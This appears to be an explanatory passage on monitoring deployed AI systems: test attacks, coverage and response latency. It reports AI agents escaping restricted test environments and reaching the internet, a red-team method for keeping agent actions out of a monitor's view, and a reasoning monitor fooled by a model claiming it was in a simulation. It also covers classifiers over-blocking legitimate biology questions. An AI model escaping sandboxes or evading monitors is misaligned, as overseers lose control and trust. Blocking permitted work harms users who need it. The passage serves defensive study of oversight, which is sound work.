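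Planted test attacks reveal a monitor failure faster. If the service sends the monitor one every hour, choosing attacks that a working monitor always flags, a complete failure lasts an average of half an hour before the next test reveals it. Sending all of them to the reviewers would be a mistake, because 24 extra alerts a day, on top of 450 others, would raise the average review time from 29 to 55 minutes. Most test attacks can stop once the monitor flags them, with an occasional one continuing through the queue to check the review and response.

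Neither a silence alarm nor a test attack on one route can detect traffic that bypasses the monitor on another. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were switched off for 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it now considers other unknown gaps more likely.

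To measure **coverage**, the operator can divide the number of valid scores by the number of requests, separately for each product, model and type of account. The request count has to come from an independent source, such as billing or network records, because the monitor's own logs don't include requests it never received. If the monitor detects half of the attacks it scores but covers 75 per cent of the traffic, it detects 37.5 per cent of all attacks, assuming attackers don't favour the uncovered part.

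Searches of old records can have the same problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents. It later discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts with a cascade, in which a first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed those. This search found no other incidents of similar severity.

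### What changed after the incidents of summer 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Meeting both targets would bring the decision to pause within an hour, compared with the five and a half hours or more it took in July.

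These targets don't limit the full detection latency, because the first 30 minutes are counted only from when a monitor surfaces the activity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report describes a human decision and says that a system to end tests when staff don't respond was still under development. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent.

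In October, OpenAI published a test of its new monitoring system on a replay of the agents' behaviour from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the real intrusion into Hugging Face. In OpenAI's earlier timeline, the agents got back onto the internet 76 hours before the intrusion, so the replay may count from a later escape. OpenAI also built the system after studying this attack, so the replay is an easier test than a new attack would be.

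A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But this is only one case, and the account comes from OpenAI.

In the one outside check so far, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI made these changes. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. They also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions out of the monitor's view. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards,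 but METR has not evaluated that claim.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. Anthropic doesn't say how quickly that person responds, but a delay matters less if the block works.

Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Reviewers also caused some delays in a related process by dismissing correct flags on faulty training environments as false positives. Anthropic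 is tightening the rules for dismissing such flags.

When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event missed the most worrying incident, which involved Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated its actions as harmless. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation of the incidents by METR, initially for eight weeks, but this is not an outside test of the new monitors.

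### Faster action and harm to legitimate users

Automatic blocking removes the wait for a human reviewer, but a reviewer might have caught a mistake. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them on.

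Anthropic defended the broad block as a way to release the model to other users sooner, given how severe misuse in biology could be. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in its tests. The retraining took weeks and removed many false positives while keeping automatic action, but the classifier still blocked legitimate professional research in areas such as virology.

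Users also need to know when a monitor has acted. Some Fable 5 safeguards concerning AI development originally switched models without telling the user. After complaints, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would make every switch visible. If a switch is hidden, users may blame the model for a poor answer, and the operator loses their reports of false positives. But visible blocks also help attackers find out which wording gets through.

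An operator can reduce the harm by matching the response to the probability p that a flagged request is an attack. If acting immediately prevents damage worth B in a real attack and costs a harmless user H, automatic action is worthwhile when:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose waiting for a reviewer allows an attack to do another $100 of damage. The costs to harmless users below are also invented.

| Automatic response | Cost to a harmless user | Minimum probability of an attack |
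|---|---|---|
| Hold the message until someone reviews it | $2 | 2% |
| Switch the user to a less capable assistant | $10 | 9% |
| Suspend the account | $300 | 75% |

At the email service, about one flag in ten is a real attack. Holding every flagged message would cost harmless users about $900 a day and prevent about $5,000 of damage. Suspending every flagged account would cost them $135,000 to prevent the same damage, so the service should suspend automatically only when the evidence is much stronger.

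The probabilities must come from the outcomes of past reviews at each score, not from the scores themselves. B also depends on how long flags wait for review. If reviewers reached each flag in five minutes instead of half an hour, and damage built up steadily, B would fall to about $17 and automatic suspension would require a probability of about 95 per cent.
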